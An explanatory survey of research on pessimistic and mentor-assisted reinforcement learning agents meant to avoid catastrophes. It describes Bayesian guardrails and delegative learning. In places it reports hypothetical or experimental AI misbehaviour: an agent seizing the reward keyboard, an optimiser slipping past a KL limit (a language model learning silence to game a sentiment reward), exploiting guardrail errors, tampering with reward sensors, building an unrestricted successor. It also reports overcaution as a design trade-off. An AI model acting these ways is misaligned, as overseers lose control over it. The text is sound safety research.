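A world-model assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward, given the history and the agent's latest action. The agent starts with a countable class of world-models, meaning that they can be listed one by one, as computer programs can. It gives each a positive prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. The class must include the true environment. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent considers a reward of 0 possible, but the rewards it receives never fall below some small positive number.

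A parameter β, between 0 and 1, sets the degree of pessimism. At each step, the agent ranks the world-models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their total weight exceeds β. It then finds the policy with the highest worst-case value over this set. Value is again expected discounted reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlike the candidate models in a robust MDP, which the designer supplies, this set comes from the posterior and so changes as the agent learns.

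Suppose a rover has four world-models and can take either a familiar road or a shortcut that it has never tried.

| World-model | Posterior weight | Value of the road | Value of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0 |

With β = 0.85, the rover considers only A and B. The shortcut has a worst case of 0.8, compared with 0.6 for the road, so the rover takes the shortcut. With β = 0.95, it must also consider C, which lowers the shortcut's worst case to 0.1, so the rover stays on the road. An agent that maximised expected reward would take the shortcut, which averages 0.79 over the four models, compared with 0.59 for the road.

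### When the agent asks

The agent also keeps a posterior over models of the mentor's policy, which it updates whenever the mentor acts. At each step, it decides whether to ask as follows:

1. It calculates Y, the worst-case value of its own best policy.
2. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random from its posteriors, and calculates X, the value of following that mentor-model in that world-model.
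3. It draws a random positive number Z, for example uniformly between 0 and 2.
4. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is 0, the mentor chooses the next action. Otherwise, the agent follows its own policy.

For the rover with β = 0.95, Y is 0.5. If the draw in step 2 gives X = 0.8, the rover asks when Z is below 0.3, which has a 15 per cent probability. If X is 0.4, it doesn't ask.

Because the agent compares X with Y + Z, it asks the mentor for help when the mentor may know a better way to earn reward. Z can be arbitrarily small, so the agent sometimes asks even when the mentor's possible advantage is slight, but it is less likely to ask as that advantage shrinks.

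Cohen and Hutter call Y = 0 the "zero condition". It holds when every policy would earn nothing under at least one model in the set. The mentor always acts when the condition holds, and the agent's safety depends on this rule. Since the true rewards are always positive, the condition holds only finitely many times.

### Matching the mentor in the long run

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy at least approaches the value of the mentor's, and the probability of asking the mentor goes to 0, though the agent may never stop asking entirely.

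The proof relies on a lemma about Bayesian learning. If the truth has positive prior weight, the predictions of all the models in the top set eventually converge to the truth about whatever the agent keeps observing. Suppose the mentor's policy remained better than the agent's by some fixed margin. The agent would keep asking the mentor, so it would keep seeing what the mentor does and what happens as a result. Every model in the top set would eventually give the correct value for the mentor's policy. The mentor's policy would then have a higher worst-case value than the agent's own, which is impossible because the agent always picks the policy with the highest worst-case value.

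Like asymptotic optimality, this result does not count the loss from any trap the agent has already entered, because it compares the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current position. It also gives no rate of convergence. Cohen and Hutter knew of no finite-time performance bounds for agents in environments this general, and traps rule out ordinary regret bounds. Kosoy obtains regret bounds for a related design by limiting the agent to finitely many hypotheses.

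### Respecting precedent

Another theorem deals with traps. For any event E, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never make E happen unless the mentor has already done so. An event is any set of histories that each end with an action, and it happens when the latest action completes one of them. For the rover, E might be "driving onto a slope steeper than 30 degrees".

The proof uses a model that is identical to the true environment until E happens and gives a reward of 0 from then on. We can call this the doom model for E.

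1. The agent's class contains the doom model, provided that the class is rich enough to include programs that run the true model and also check for E.
2. Until E happens, the doom model and the truth make identical predictions, so no observation changes the ratio between their weights.
3. The posterior weight of the truth is unlikely ever to fall far. The chance that it ever drops to 1/c of its prior weight is at most 1/c. If the chance were higher, someone could make money on average in a fair game, by buying a share whose price is 1 divided by that weight and selling once the price had risen c-fold. By step 2, the same limit applies to the doom model while E has not happened.
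4. The models outside the top set have a total weight below 1 − β. If the doom model weighs more than 1 − β, it must be in the set.
5. Any policy whose next action causes E then has a worst-case value of 0. If some other policy has a positive worst case, the agent prefers it. If none does, the zero condition holds and the mentor acts.

The agent can therefore fail only if the doom model's weight falls from its prior value w to 1 − β or less. Setting c = w/(1 − β) in step 3 gives

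probability of failure ≤ (1 − β) / w.

If the doom model has a prior weight of one in a million, a failure bound of 1 per cent requires 1 − β to be 0.01 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸, so β must be 0.99999999. With β = 0.99, the formula gives a bound of 10,000, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1.

Designers don't have to specify E. The argument depends only on whether the weight of the truth ever falls too far, so one value of β protects simultaneously against every event whose doom model has at least the required weight. In a forum post announcing Cohen and Hutter's design, Cohen gives the example "everyone is probably about to be dead". Designers need only an upper limit on how hard it is to compute whether such an event has happened.

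However, the theorem covers only what an action causes immediately. If the rover turns onto a road that leads over a cliff ten steps later, the relevant event is "taking an action that will probably lead to a fall". Cohen points out that this also counts as an event, but it may be much harder to compute than the fall itself, and the class of world-models may not be rich enough to cover it.

### How large β has to be

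The prior weight of the doom model depends on how complicated the world and the event are. A common choice of prior gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. If the true environment took 1,000 bits to describe and the check for E took 20 more, a failure bound of 1 per cent would require 1 − β to be smaller than 10⁻³⁰⁰.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor can act alone for a while first. The posterior at the end of that period serves as the prior in the theorem. If this raises the weight of the truth to 1/2, only the 20 bits for E still matter. The doom model's weight is then about 5 × 10⁻⁷, and 1 − β can be about 5 × 10⁻⁹.

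The calculation is feasible only for tiny problems. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that searches every possible future up to some horizon. With a discount factor of 0.9 and values accurate to 0.01, it has to look 44 steps ahead. If each step has 20 possible combinations of action, observation and reward, that makes about 10⁵⁷ futures. Cohen suggests approximating the worst case with an adversary that searches for a simple world-model that fits the past but in which the agent's plan does badly. The adversary might fail to find the doom model, and then the proof would no longer apply.

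### Actions the mentor would never take

The event E can also be "taking an action that the mentor would never take in this situation". The mentor never does this by definition, and the agent probably never does it before the mentor does, so the probability that the agent only ever takes actions the mentor might take approaches 1 as β approaches 1. Cohen and Hutter call this corollary "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do". It holds only if working out which actions the mentor would never take is easy enough for the class of world-models.

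The agent does not become a copy of the mentor, however large β is. Suppose the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, and the reward is 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails. The mentor's average reward is 0.75 per step. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time. An observer who watches long enough will become 99 per cent sure that the choices are not being made by a fair coin. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would probably never become that sure.

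The safety theorem also applies to the event that the observer becomes 99 per cent sure. If β is large enough, the agent probably won't choose the head that convinces the observer. Since the event is certain to happen, the mentor will probably complete it, by tossing heads in a position that the agent's earlier choices created. A trusted mentor therefore has to act safely even in situations that the mentor alone would hardly ever have reached.

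### Every history is new

Every moment is new in some way, if only because the agent has never reached that step before. For example, the agent's class can include a model that matches the true environment until the millionth step and predicts zero reward from then on. If this model is in the top set when that step arrives, every action has a worst-case value of 0 and the mentor must act.

This doesn't paralyse the agent, because the next positive reward rules that model out for good. The models for different steps also share a limited total weight, so fewer than 10⁸ of them can each weigh more than 10⁻⁸ at the same time. Under a prior that favours short programs, most step numbers need too long a description to get that much weight. For any fixed β, the agent eventually meets the last new event that is simple enough to stop it.

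The mentor may have to stay available far longer than one might expect from the limit theorems. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider the simplest event that has not yet happened but will. They prove that its complexity grows more slowly over time than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous data sets.

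### Would a safe agent be useful?

Cohen conceded in the forum post that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act, and that at a safe value of β it might never become much better than a person. Rohin Shah, who reviewed the paper for the Alignment Newsletter, doubted that a method with no information about what people value could both rule out every catastrophe and remain useful enough to replace other AI techniques. A safe agent might end up always deferring. The theorem on asking excludes this in the limit, but no theorem limits how long the agent may keep deferring.

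Cohen and Hutter reply informally that people "very often" fail to exploit patterns that, given what they have seen, are 99 per cent likely to be real. For that reason, Cohen and Hutter expect a 99 per cent pessimistic agent to do modestly better than a human mentor.

The safety bound required a β much closer to 1, but the number of observations needed grows slowly as β approaches 1. If each observation doubles the odds that a pattern is real, an agent that starts at even odds needs 7 observations to reach 99 per cent and 27 to reach 99.999999 per cent. However, ordinary observations don't count against a model that predicts disaster only after something nobody has tried. The agent can therefore become very good at exploiting familiar things, but it can't learn that a new one is harmless unless the mentor tries it.

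The agent is just as reluctant in an emergency. A reader of Cohen and Hutter's post called it an interesting sort of conservative, one "that cannot be roused to (extreme) action by extreme circumstance". If only an unprecedented action can save the rover, the mentor has to take it.

Cohen suspects that a much smaller β would prevent one important failure. Suppose an operator types in the agent's rewards, and two models fit everything the agent has seen. In one, rewards depend on how satisfied the operators are, and in the other, on which keys someone presses. An agent that gave enough weight to the second model might seize the keyboard and everything that threatened its control of it. A pessimistic agent with both models in its top set would value this plan no more highly than the satisfaction model predicts, which is presumably very little. Cohen and Hutter present this only as an informal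 argument. It assumes that the satisfaction model is among the most probable, but it doesn't require any doom model.

### A pessimistic imitator

Some of these problems become easier if the agent only has to copy the mentor. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) drop the rewards and keep a posterior over the mentor's possible policies. For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any plausible policy gives it. When the policies disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1, and the imitator queries the mentor with the remaining probability. Suppose one policy goes left with probability 0.7 and right with 0.3, while another gives each 0.5. The imitator goes left with probability 0.5, right with 0.3, and queries the mentor with 0.2.

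A policy counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the total weight of all the policies ranked at or above it. If the mentor's true policy has prior weight w, it stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. If w is one in a million, α must again be 10⁻⁸ for this bound to guarantee at most a 1 per cent chance of ever excluding the mentor's policy.

Unlike the 2020 agent, the imitator has a finite bound on its questions. If we cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the results over all time, the expected total is at most

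A α⁻³ (24/w + 12),

where A is the number of actions.

Cohen and colleagues simulated an imitator that recommends restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency. It considers about half a million possible policies, and a client quits if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4 per cent of the recommendations, and no client quit. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so it is evidently very loose, at least in this small example.

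The guarantee still requires the mentor's true policy to be among the hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption infeasible in many contexts, because a computational model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. They hope that a close approximation would also keep bad events unlikely, but have not proved it.

### Why ordinary imitation is not enough

Developers of language models already use a version of "don't do anything I wouldn't do". They start with a model that imitates human text and penalize it for moving too far from that starting point during reinforcement learning. The penalty is usually the KL divergence, which measures how much evidence the new policy's actions would give, on average, that they did not come from the original policy. Cohen and colleagues prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty can fail when the imitator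 is a Bayesian predictor that weighs all computable policies.

The proof uses something like a doom model of the person instead of the world. Every hypothesis about how the person behaves has a twin that predicts the same behaviour until a simple new event E, and after that predicts whatever maximises the agent's reward. No observation before E can distinguish the two. If the twin's program is 20 bits longer, it has about a millionth of the original's weight. So once E happens, the imitator must assign a probability of at least about one in a million to a switch to pure reward maximisation, even if the person would never make that switch.

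A one-in-a-million chance of the switch would be safe if the agent only sampled actions from the imitator, but an optimiser can seek the switch out. This incurs a one-off KL penalty of about 14 nats (the natural-logarithm unit) and almost none afterwards, however long the agent runs. More data on the person's behaviour does not raise this penalty unless it makes simple new events rarer.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher and rewarded it for positive sentiment in a student's replies, with a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The agent learned to say nothing, because the student then also said nothing, and an empty reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Switching to silence used a lot of the KL budget, but staying silent after that used little. Another language model, used as a judge,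 rated the agent with 20 nats above plain Mixtral in only 11 per cent of comparisons.

A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that the base model would produce in roughly one conversation out of 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly respond to a student's remarks with silence. The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser amplifies simple behaviour that the imitator has not ruled out. It does not test whether policies that maximise reward are simple in general.

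Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the drift from the pessimistic imitator instead. As long as the person's actual policy is in its plausible set, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. Any limit on drift is then at least as strict as one that uses the person's actual policy, and it still forbids actions the person would never take. The slogan becomes "Don't do anything I mightn't do". When the plausible policies disagree, the limit may be impossible to satisfy, so the agent must be able to refuse to act and ask for help. Cohen and colleagues could not test this remedy, because nobody knows how to approximate the pessimistic imitator efficiently. They also expect any such limit to restrict how far the agent can surpass people.

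### Bounding the probability of harm

Pessimism can also be built into a separate guardrail that checks another agent's actions. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare such a guardrail to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is true, so if even the most worried member thinks an action is safe enough, it is. The guardrail selects plausible theories by the same α rule as the pessimistic imitator and rejects an action if the probability of harm under any of them exceeds a set limit.

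Suppose the rover's four world-models, A to D, put the probability of harm from the shortcut at 0.01, 0.02, 0.5 and 0.9, and the limit is 0.1. The posterior-weighted average is 0.07, so a guardrail that averages allows the shortcut. With α = 0.05, the plausible models are A, B and C, and the highest estimate among them is 0.5, so a guardrail that uses the highest estimate blocks the shortcut. With α = 0.1, the plausible set excludes C, the highest estimate is 0.02, and the same guardrail allows the shortcut. If α is less than δ times the true model's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate is at least the true probability of harm at every step. When data come independently from one fixed distribution, the true model eventually dominates the posterior, and a simpler rule is enough.

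Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit with ten arms that explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold, so the agent's objective conflicts with safety. They ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps for each setting. With α close to 1, the cautious guardrail rarely rejected anything and the agent often died. With α close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. In between, it had no clear advantage over the guardrail that averages, performing much like it and sometimes giving less reward and more deaths.

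The first open problem they list is overcaution, because a simple theory can fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful. They suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, as in the 2020 design. Another problem is that an agent might learn to exploit errors in the guardrail's estimates.

The guardrail also handles a version of the keyboard problem. The theories "harm has occurred" and "someone has recorded harm" explain the data equally well as long as the records are accurate. A small enough α keeps both theories in the plausible set. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the true theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

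### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets similar protection without taking a worst case over models. The agent maximises expected reward under a prior that covers all computable environments. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. Once the agent regularly gets good rewards, trying something new could gain it little and, under its prior, could lose it a great deal.

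A mentor takes over whenever the best expected value falls to −1 or below. With L = 1,000, a 0.2 per cent probability that every future reward will be −1,000 is enough to trigger a takeover. Mentors also take over at random times so that the agent can learn from them. At step t, a random takeover starts with probability t^(−1/3). With a discount factor of 0.9, a mentor controls about 20 per cent of the steps around step one million and about 3 per cent around step one billion.

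Unlike the 2020 agent, this one has a convergence rate. On all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps, it does at least about as well as the best mentor would from the same position. The expected number of takeovers for safety is also finite, at most

L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w),

where γ is the discount factor and w is the prior weight of the truth. For L = 1,000, γ = 0.9 and w = 10⁻⁶, that is about 138,000 steps.

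If the shortest program that checks for an event E has K bits, and L is at least 2^(K + C) for some fixed constant C, the agent never causes E before a mentor does. This guarantee holds with certainty, however complex the environment is. The earlier proof needed the weight of one particular doom model to stay high. In this proof, every model that fits the past has a doom twin, so the twins together always have enough weight. Each extra bit in the program doubles the required L, and with a larger L the mentor takes over more often.

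Ebtekar and Cohen formalize novelty with "stopping complexity", the length of the shortest program that reads through the history and halts at exactly the present moment. If that program is short, something simple sets the present apart from the past, and the agent defers to a mentor. The agent defers more readily at step 1,000,000 than at step 1,048,391, because the first number is simpler to describe.

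The agent is still incomputable, and it avoids novel outcomes, including good ones. If an outcome requires more skill than any mentor has, the agent won't be the first to reach it. Its safety depends on mentors who avoid disasters even when they take over in situations that another policy created. The agent might also build a successor without these restrictions, and a mentor who then took over could be powerless to stop the successor.

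### Can we trust the predictor?

All these designs assume that the agent or guardrail has an accurate posterior. In practice, a neural network would have to approximate it, and the network might underestimate harm in just the cases that matter. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses this risk. Its predictor learns to estimate the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. The training data separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people say instead of imitating it. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. When it serves as a guardrail, the system withholds an answer if the predicted odds of harm from releasing it are too far above those from abstaining.

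They prove that the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training begins, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues argue that both factors are small but don't measure either. They expect R to be small because a serious disaster would require many coordinated errors, and C to be small because training has no signal that favours such errors. The theorem doesn't cover a single honest mistake that causes great harm, or a danger that the true posterior itself misses because the data contain too little evidence of it. In the latter case, the 2020 agent differs because it treats a simple event it has never seen as a possible disaster.

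## Delegating risky actions to a mentor: delegative reinforcement learning

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent eventually does as well as its mentor, but no theorem limits how long it may keep asking the mentor for help. Kosoy proves such a limit for delegative reinforcement learning and bounds the reward the agent loses while it learns. However, the proofs assume a much simpler setting, with finitely many states, actions and hypotheses.

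On each round, the agent either acts itself or delegates, which means the mentor chooses and carries out the action. After delegating, the agent sees what the mentor did and which state followed. It knows the reward of every state from the start, but not how actions lead from one state to another.

The agent begins with N equally likely hypotheses. Each one pairs a set of transition probabilities with a policy for the mentor, so the mentor's choices are evidence about the environment. If the mentor drives down a path, the agent stops giving weight to hypotheses in which the path is a trap, because under those the mentor would have avoided it.

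### What the mentor has to do

Kosoy calls a mentor ε-sane if two conditions hold in every state:

- The mentor never takes an action that lowers the best long-run value still achievable.
- With probability above ε, the mentor takes an action that is optimal in the long run.

The first condition rules out traps but still allows an action that wastes ten steps, because ten steps make no difference to the average over a very long future.

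A sane mentor can therefore perform badly. Suppose there are ten buttons, none with lasting effects, and only one gives a reward, of 1. A mentor who presses buttons uniformly at random is ε-sane for any ε below 0.1, but gets only 0.1 reward per step on average. An agent that always delegates to this mentor is safe, but loses an average of 0.9 reward per step forever. Regret in this section is relative to the best policy for the true environment, so the agent has to learn when to stop delegating.

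### The algorithm

The algorithm is a variant of Thompson sampling. The designer chooses an interval length T and a threshold η.

1. At the start of each interval, the agent draws a hypothesis from its posterior.
2. At each step, it looks up the best long-run action under that hypothesis.
3. If every surviving hypothesis gives the mentor some chance of taking that action, the agent takes it. If even one says the mentor would never take it, the agent delegates.
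4. The agent updates its posterior on the new state and on the mentor's choice, if there was one.
5. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below η. If this removes the hypothesis it was following, it spends the rest of the interval on actions that pass the test in step 3, and delegates when there are none.

Only step 3 makes the agent cautious. It doesn't assume the worst about rewards, and it doesn't need a separate description of danger because it treats any action the mentor might take as safe.

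Suppose a rover makes one supply trip per round. A trip by road earns 0.5. A shortcut earns 1 if the ground is firm, but if it is soft, the rover sinks and never earns anything again. The mentor takes the shortcut on 20 per cent of trips under the "firm" hypothesis and always takes the road under the "soft" hypothesis. With T = 3 and η = 0.05, a run might go as follows.

| Round | Hypothesis followed | Its best action | What happens | Probability of "firm" afterwards |
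|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Soft | Road | The rover takes the road itself | 0.50 |
| 4 | Firm | Shortcut | The rover delegates and the mentor takes the road | 0.44 |
| 5 | Firm | Shortcut | The rover delegates and the mentor takes the road | 0.39 |
| 6 | Firm | Shortcut | The rover delegates and the mentor takes the shortcut | 1 |
| 7 onwards | Firm | Shortcut | The rover takes the shortcut itself | 1 |

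The rover learns nothing in the first three rounds because both hypotheses predict the same result from the road. In round 6, the mentor does something impossible under the "soft" hypothesis, which rules that hypothesis out, so the rover never needs to ask the mentor again.

If the ground is soft, the mentor keeps to the road. Each delegated trip multiplies the odds of "firm" by 0.8, so after 14 trips the probability of "firm" drops below 0.05. The rover then discards that hypothesis and takes the road without asking, so it never drives on the shortcut.

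If the ground is firm, there is still a 4.4 per cent chance that the mentor takes the road 14 times in a row. The rover then wrongly rules out firm ground and permanently gives up half the available reward.

The second condition on the mentor keeps the number of delegated trips small. If a mentor took the shortcut on only 1 per cent of trips when the ground was firm, the rover would need to delegate 293 trips, instead of 14, to conclude that the ground was soft.

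### Doing better than the mentor

When the ground is firm, the mentor averages 0.6 per trip and the rover eventually earns 1. The mentor only has to show that the shortcut is safe, and the rover can then take it every time.

The gap can be far larger in tasks with many steps. For example, a repair might take ten correct actions in a row, with any mistake sending the repairer back to the start. A mentor who gets each action right with probability 0.1 completes the repair on one attempt in ten billion. An agent following the right hypothesis delegates the first step until the mentor gets it right, which takes ten tries on average. It then performs that step itself and delegates only the next one. After about a hundred delegations, it can do the whole repair alone.

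Plaut and colleagues, who measure their own agent against its mentor, list this as one of the differences between the two approaches.

### What the bounds guarantee

With a discount factor of γ, the agent's effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 10,000 when γ is 0.9999. Normalised regret is the discounted reward lost, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Averaged over the hypotheses, Kosoy proves that it is at most a constant times

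ηN + t/T + √((1 − γ)T ln N / η) + (1 − γ)T ln N (1/ε + A) / η².

Here A is the number of actions and t measures how much reward can be lost through a recoverable mistake, also averaged over the hypotheses. The first term covers the chance of discarding the true hypothesis. The second is the loss from changing plans between intervals, for example when the rover is halfway to one site and samples a hypothesis under which another site is better. The third is the reward lost by following wrong hypotheses, and the last is the loss from leaving choices to a mentor who may choose poorly.

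A long interval reduces the second term but keeps the agent on a wrong hypothesis for longer. A low threshold makes it less likely to discard the truth, but it has to ask more. The best balance sets η in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Then all four terms shrink at the same rate, and

normalised regret is of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4).

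If the horizon grows from 10,000 steps to 100 million, the bound on the average loss per step falls to a tenth, while the bound on the number of delegations grows only tenfold. The fraction of steps delegated to the mentor therefore goes to zero as the horizon grows. The bound on delegations holds only with high probability, because an agent that has discarded the true hypothesis may behave arbitrarily.

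The number of delegations is limited because each one gives the agent information on average. The agent delegates only when its surviving hypotheses disagree about the mentor. When it is following a hypothesis, the mentor takes the action with probability above ε under that hypothesis, but never takes it under others with a total probability of at least η. Watching the mentor then provides, on average, information of at least a constant times ηε. The agent initially lacks only ln N of information, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε).

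This guarantee still allows a small chance of ruin, because regret is an average over outcomes. A normalised regret of 0.01 is compatible with a 1 per cent chance of immediate ruin and perfect performance otherwise. Kosoy describes discarding hypotheses as letting the agent take calculated risks. If the agent discards the true hypothesis, nothing stops it from entering a trap. The proof limits the chance of this to η(N − 1), averaged over the hypotheses. With the recommended settings, an η of one in a million requires a horizon of roughly 10²⁴ steps, ignoring constants. A designer can choose a smaller η for a shorter horizon, but the limit on delegations then grows as 1/η.

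### Limits of the design

The bounds depend heavily on the number of hypotheses, N. For any single hypothesis, the regret bound grows slightly faster than N^(3/2), so keeping the same bound when N doubles requires a horizon more than 64 times as long. Suppose there are three actions, ε is 0.1 and t is 10. Even if the unspecified constant were 1, guaranteeing regret of at most 0.1 would take a horizon of about 63 million steps with two hypotheses and 7 × 10¹⁸ with a hundred. Ten independent yes-or-no questions about the terrain produce 1,024 hypotheses. Kosoy expects other bounds are possible, for instance in terms of the number of states and actions, but leaves them to future work.

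The designer also has to set η and T in advance, using γ, ε and t, so an agent tuned for one horizon has no guarantee for a longer one.

The number of states must also be finite, because losses that are each too small to count as a trap can add up. Suppose a rover packs one item per step, either fuel or spare parts, and decides when to set off. The trip lasts as long as the packing did, and the rover earns reward at a rate equal to the share of its cargo that turns out to be useful. Only fuel is useful in one possible world, and only spare parts are useful in the other. Each wrong item reduces the total reward by about one step's worth, so a mentor who picks each item by tossing a coin avoids disaster and often picks correctly. But the mentor behaves identically in both worlds, and the rover sees no reward until it is too late to repack. Any strategy therefore loses at least half the possible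 reward in one of the worlds. A model with a fixed number of states can't describe this problem as packing times grow without limit, because it can't keep count of the cargo.

The assumption about the mentor's safety is the hardest to relax. Suppose the "soft" hypothesis includes a 1 in 10,000 chance per trip that the mentor takes the shortcut by mistake. Both hypotheses now give the mentor some chance of taking it, so the shortcut passes the test in step 3. A rover that draws "firm" at the start then drives into the sand without asking. The theorem excludes this case by requiring the mentor to be sane under every hypothesis, but a designer who models people realistically would violate that requirement. Requiring a minimum probability, rather than any probability above zero, would block this particular shortcut, but Kosoy's proof doesn't cover the modified test.

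As in Cohen and Hutter's design, the mentor must also be safe in states that only the agent would have created. For example, an engineer who would never start building a dangerous reactor may not know how to take over one that an agent has half built.

### Corruption and approaching disasters

Kosoy developed the design in a series of forum posts. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, only the mentor can see the rewards. That version covers more general environments, but its mentor must be more likely to choose the optimal action than any other. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017) lets the agent see the rewards too, so the weaker condition on the mentor is enough.

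The 2017 post also allows for "corrupt" states, in which neither the reward signal nor the mentor is reliable. For example, the agent might have tampered with the sensor that measures its reward. The mentor only needs to be sane in uncorrupted states, but it must not lead the agent into corrupt ones. MIRI's *New paper* (2019), which announced Kosoy's paper, explains that under certain assumptions the agent's reward and advice channels are safe from tampering, including by the mentor. The protection against traps also covers harmful changes the agent might make to itself.

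Kosoy considered the condition still unrealistic for people because it assumes a mentor who can already avoid every catastrophe. If a disaster is approaching, each wasted step makes it more likely to happen, so only a mentor who responds optimally counts as sane, and such a mentor hardly needs the agent's help.

*Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* (2017) therefore divides the uncorrupted states into safe ones and dangerous ones, where a disaster may happen at any moment. In dangerous states, the mentor may lose some long-run value. Suppose a fuel tank has a one in a thousand chance of exploding at each step until someone closes the right valves in the right order. A mentor who takes 5,000 steps to find the order has a 0.7 per cent chance of surviving. An agent that needs only 20 steps, including those it delegates, has a 98 per cent chance. The theorem shows that, under suitable conditions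 on the rate of disaster and the time needed to prevent it, the agent almost certainly prevents a disaster that the mentor alone would almost certainly fail to prevent.

Kosoy's later overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), still lists the problem of traps as open. It notes that when traps are possible, even approximating the best Bayesian plan is NP-hard for a small number of deterministic hypotheses. The delegating agent avoids that calculation by planning for one hypothesis at a time. The overview also suggests starting from actions already known to be safe, using them to discover others, and comparing the agent with the best policy that uses only actions the agent could have discovered this way. With a rich set of hypotheses, though, the agent could identify new safe actions only approximately.

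### Asking for a trial run

*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019) gives the other early regret bound for a learner with outside help. Here the learner specifies a policy and asks to see what happens when someone else runs it. At a junction with a pit on one side, the rover could ask for a trial run of "go left" before moving. The helper doesn't have to know a good action, but it needs somewhere to try bad ones, such as an accurate simulator.

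Their algorithm requests help only when it needs it. In a large class of multichain MDPs, its regret grows as √T over T steps, while the total length of the trial runs grows only as log T. Ignoring constants, a million steps would give a regret of 1,000 and 14 steps of trial runs. For a horizon of a million, Kosoy's rates give a total loss of about 32,000 and 32 delegations, though the two papers define regret differently. In small grid worlds, their algorithm outperformed R-max and UCRL, another optimistic algorithm.

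Plaut and colleagues point out that this regret bound depends on an environment-specific parameter and grows linearly with the number of states. Their more basic objection to both designs is that, with finitely many states and enough time, an agent could ask about every state it will ever meet, but a real agent never sees exactly the same state twice.

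## Asking for help in unfamiliar situations: avoiding catastrophe in online learning

An agent that never meets the same state twice has to judge whether its situation is similar enough to a past one for a mentor's earlier answer to apply. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use this judgement in an algorithm for avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, such as a crashed vehicle or a serious medical error. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the algorithm is almost as likely as the mentor to avoid catastrophe and needs to ask for help on a shrinking share of steps.

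### The chance of surviving the whole run

At each step t, the agent sees an input x_t and either acts or queries the mentor and takes the mentor's action. The payoff μ_t(x_t, a) is the chance that action a avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is therefore the chance of getting through the whole run safely. Regret compares the agent's product with the mentor's on the same inputs. If m(x) is the mentor's action for input x and a_t is the agent's action at step t,

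regret = Π μ_t(x_t, m(x_t)) − Π μ_t(x_t, a_t),

where each product runs over all T steps.

Sublinear regret on the sum of payoffs is too weak a goal. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and a rover adds a risk of 1/√T at each of T steps. The added risks sum to √T, which is sublinear, but over 10,000 steps the rover's chance of survival is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to go to zero as T grows, which they call subconstant regret. Risk still accumulates during any one run, and the total can be smaller for a longer run only because an agent that plans for more steps is more careful at every step.

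The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality it would see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so its behaviour doesn't depend on the payoffs. A single run therefore satisfies the guarantee for every payoff function that meets the assumptions.

### Local generalization

The main assumption, local generalization, is that an answer the mentor gave for one input is nearly as good for a similar one. For some constant L and all inputs x and x′,

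|μ_t(x, m(x)) − μ_t(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′).

Both payoffs are for the current input x, one from the mentor's action for x and the other from copying the mentor's action for x′. Suppose inputs are slopes in degrees and L is 0.01. If the mentor drove straight up a slope of 12 degrees, driving straight up one of 12.5 degrees is at most 0.005 worse than the mentor's action there. The mentor may switch from driving straight to taking a detour between those two slopes, as long as the two actions have similar payoffs near the switch.

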